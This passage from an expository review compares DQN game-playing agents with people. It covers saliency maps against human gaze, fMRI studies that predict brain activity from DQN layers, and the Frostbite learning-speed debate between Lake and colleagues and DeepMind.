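where Q is the share of human gaze on a pixel and P is the pixel's share of the agent's map. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. This measure punishes an agent mainly for missing what people look at. Suppose people divide their gaze equally between the ball and the paddle. An agent whose map is half on the score display, with the rest divided between ball and paddle, gets 0.69. An agent whose map is entirely on the paddle gets about 17. Guo and colleagues wanted a measure like this because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so an agent isn't necessarily wrong to depend on something outside their gaze.

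The maps' average correlation with human gaze was 0.17 for untrained networks and 0.32 for trained ones. Training made the maps more human-like, but more than half of the final similarity was already present in the untrained networks. A correlation of 0.32 leaves about 90% of the variation in one map unexplained by the other.

The agents' scores and their similarity to human gaze rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.81. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since any two things that improve with training will correlate. In Breakout, the score correlated at 0.66 with similarity to gaze, but also at 0.64 with similarity to a map showing only what was moving.

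The discount factor also affected how closely the maps matched human gaze. The match was closest at 0.9, where a reward 22 decisions away counts for only a tenth of its value, so an agent can look more human by being more short-sighted than human players are. In Breakout, the agents trained with 0.9 depended mostly on the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 depended on the display of remaining lives. In Seaquest, a discount of 0.99 or more shifted the map towards the oxygen bar. People care about oxygen too, but they can remember the level and glance at it now and then.

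The agents could focus on the right thing and still choose a bad move. Their maps were more like human gaze than usual just before they lost a life in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Seaquest example, both the agent's map and the predicted human gaze were on the empty oxygen bar, but the agent didn't surface.

A smaller comparison included DQN, Rainbow, A2C and other algorithms. Networks with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps, and the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.30 in Frostbite (not significant) to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Guo and colleagues cropped out the score display because networks that predict values respond to it. Cropping it makes the algorithms easier to compare, but it also removes a likely difference between DQN and people from the comparison.

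Even a close match wouldn't show that an agent uses what it sees the way a person does. For example, a Pong agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle would be easy to miss on such a map.

### Predicting brain activity from a DQN

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for 4.5 hours each while they played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers then ran the screens each person had seen through a DQN that had been trained on the same game but had never learned from human play.

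They reduced each of the four hidden layers to its 100 strongest directions of variation, which gave 400 numbers x for each moment. For every voxel they fitted a weighted sum,

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀

on some of the recordings and tested it on the others. This is a linear probe whose target is the brain instead of the game.

The sums predicted activity in motor and premotor areas and along the dorsal visual stream, a pathway from the visual areas to the parietal lobe that helps turn sight into movement. They predicted activity less well in the ventral stream, which is more involved in recognising objects.

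Cross and colleagues tested simpler explanations by trying to predict the same voxels from four other sources: the participants' button presses, the main patterns in the raw pixels, a DQN trained on a different game, and a network trained only to compress and rebuild screens. The DQN trained on the game being played predicted best in five of the six participants. This is good evidence that training on a game's reward adds something the brain also tracks. They did not test an untrained DQN, which would have separated the effect of training from that of the network's design.

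Pong gives the clearest idea of what the brain and the network share. The researchers labelled the positions of the ball and paddles, and the ball's velocity, in each frame, then tested whether moments with similar labels also had similar activity in the network. The correlation was 0.53 in the third layer and 0.55 in the fourth, compared with 0.06 for raw pixels. Moments with similar labels also tended to have similar patterns of brain activity. In Enduro, a filter that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in every participant, while one that detected the score was among the worst in five of the six.

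A linear formula applied to the network's hidden layers also predicted whether a player was steering left or right, with 84% accuracy in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, where guessing would give 50%. But a network can evidently hold information that predicts players' moves and still differ greatly from them in skill. Cross and colleagues report in their supplement that participants won about as many points as they lost in Pong, while their DQN won by 17 on average.

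Predicting brain activity from the network has the same limitation as any successful probe, because the units that make the prediction work may not affect the network's Q-values. The fitting step also selects whichever of the 400 numbers improve the prediction, so it can find a match between two systems that use information about the ball in different ways. The results are evidence that both systems contain the information, but not that the brain computes Q-values or that the DQN plans.

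*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 people and included Breakout. It compared a plain DQN with Ape-X and with SEED, a recurrent agent. It also filled the main gap in the earlier controls by testing the network design without training, and found that the design alone was not enough to predict brain activity.

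Their plain DQN averaged only 43 points in Breakout, below the participants' 70 and far below DeepMind's 401, so it provides almost no evidence about tunnelling. Ape-X averaged 470 in Breakout and was much better in Space Invaders, but it predicted brain activity hardly any better than the plain DQN. SEED predicted brain activity better, especially in parietal and premotor areas. The researchers attribute this mainly to its memory, though it also had more units and had trained on about 40 billion frames, compared with 60 million for the plain DQN. They warn that predictive success should be "interpreted with caution".

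Networks that have never played a game can predict brain activity even better. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings of people learning unfamiliar grid games with abstract symbols. Language models that received each screen as text, without having to plan or act, predicted activity in visual areas with a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10. The best game-trained network, in a comparison that included a Double DQN, stayed below 0.015. The language models were given a list of objects with their colours and positions, which a DQN has to work out for itself. Their advantage remained when the researchers cut most of the earlier play from the text, so it doesn't seem to depend on having followed the game for long.

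Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, also found that general models predicted brain activity better than a Double DQN. But their DQN baseline used only how often the network chose each action, not its hidden layers, so it is a poor test of what a DQN represents.

### Thirty-eight days against two hours

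*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument that DQN and people learn different things. Its example is Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo, then has to enter it before time runs out.

DeepMind's professional tester had about two hours of practice per game. DQN trained on 200 million frames, about 924 hours or 38 days of play, and reused each frame about eight times. It still scored less than 10% of the tester's result in Frostbite. After the same amount of play, two later variants reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. The first had reached only about 46% after 231 hours, and after two hours it was barely better than random play.

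Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, also tried the game after watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes. Ullman scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The tester averaged 4,335 over 30 games. Ullman's and Tenenbaum's scores come from one good game each, so they aren't directly comparable with that average, but they are enough to show that a person can learn Frostbite in minutes.

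Lake and colleagues suggest that people work out what kinds of object are in the game, how they interact and what the goal is, and then plan with that model. They also point out that Frostbite gives points for every active floe, which rewards DQN for intermediate steps towards the igloo. Without those points, a person could still work out that the igloo was the goal.

Frostbite was one of DQN's weak games, so the scores are not typical. In Breakout, DQN scored more than ten times as much as the tester, but the difference in practice time applies to both games.

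### What people know before they start

A reviewer of the Frostbite paper objected that people and DQN aren't doing the same task, because a person comes to a new game after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since machines that learn like people would also have to start with rich knowledge.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters. They built a simple platform game and redrew it in several ways while keeping its structure. Some versions hid what the objects were, and others made it hard to see which things were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 to finish one of the redrawn versions. General expectations,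 such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, were especially important.

Learning time therefore depends on both how fast a player learns and how much the player already knows. DQN's 924 hours of play are good evidence that it started without the knowledge people have. They are much weaker evidence about what it knew at the end, because a slow learner could in principle reach the same understanding as people.

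The gap in how much practice agents and people need has also shrunk. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human score on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. Neural networks therefore don't always learn slowly. But EfficientZero achieved this partly by learning a model of the game, which it uses to predict the results of its moves and search ahead. Such a model is one of the things Lake and colleagues said DQN lacked.

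### New goals and the idea of a tunnel

Lake and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on learning speed. They list new goals that a person who knows Frostbite could take up at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, collecting as many fish as possible, or touching every floe exactly once. A DQN would need retraining for each one.

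The network outputs only a total value for each action. Suppose that in Frostbite "left" has a Q-value of 4 because there are fish on that side, and "right" also has a Q-value of 4 because of the ice floes there. If the goal changes to collecting only fish, left is the better choice, but the Q-values don't record where each 4 came from. The hidden layers might still separate fish from floes, and a new output layer could learn to use that. It would need more play to learn this, whereas a person could adjust after being told the new goal.

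The list is a thought experiment, and Lake and colleagues didn't test people or networks on it. It also relies on people's ability to take instructions. DQN has no input for instructions, so an agent could have a good model of Frostbite and still have no way to receive a new goal. The argument is strong evidence that DQN can't use knowledge flexibly, but weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

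The same test makes Marcus's objection that DQN has no idea what a tunnel is in Breakout more precise. Someone who understands what a tunnel is can recognise one in an unusual place, and can also clear the wall while deliberately avoiding making one. DQN would need retraining to do the second, and results on altered Breakout boards suggest that related agents fail at the first. Marcus is probably right about DQN, but this is unproven because nobody has tested it on those boards.

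In DeepMind's reply, *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues accepted the ingredients that Lake and colleagues had listed, including reasoning with models, but disagreed about where the models should come from. They wanted agents to build their own with as little hand-engineering as possible. They were defending a research programme and did not argue that DQN had such a model.

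In a later reply on the question of speed, *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019), Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues argued that slow learning over many tasks can produce an agent that learns a new one quickly. On this view, a person's years of experience are the slow part, so it is misleading to compare DQN's 38 days on a single game with a person's two hours.

The results that Botos and colleagues got on a set of grid games are relevant to both sides of this argument. Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the Frostbite paper, also worked on this study. People solved 75% of the levels, and a Double DQN solved 28% even though it trained separately on each level. A program with built-in knowledge of how such games work solved 64%, and the best language model solved 65% without any training on these games. Prior knowledge made a large difference, whether researchers built it in or a network had learned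 it from other data.

Winning a level once also helped the Double DQN less than it helped people. After that first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the level again, while the Double DQN needed 189.
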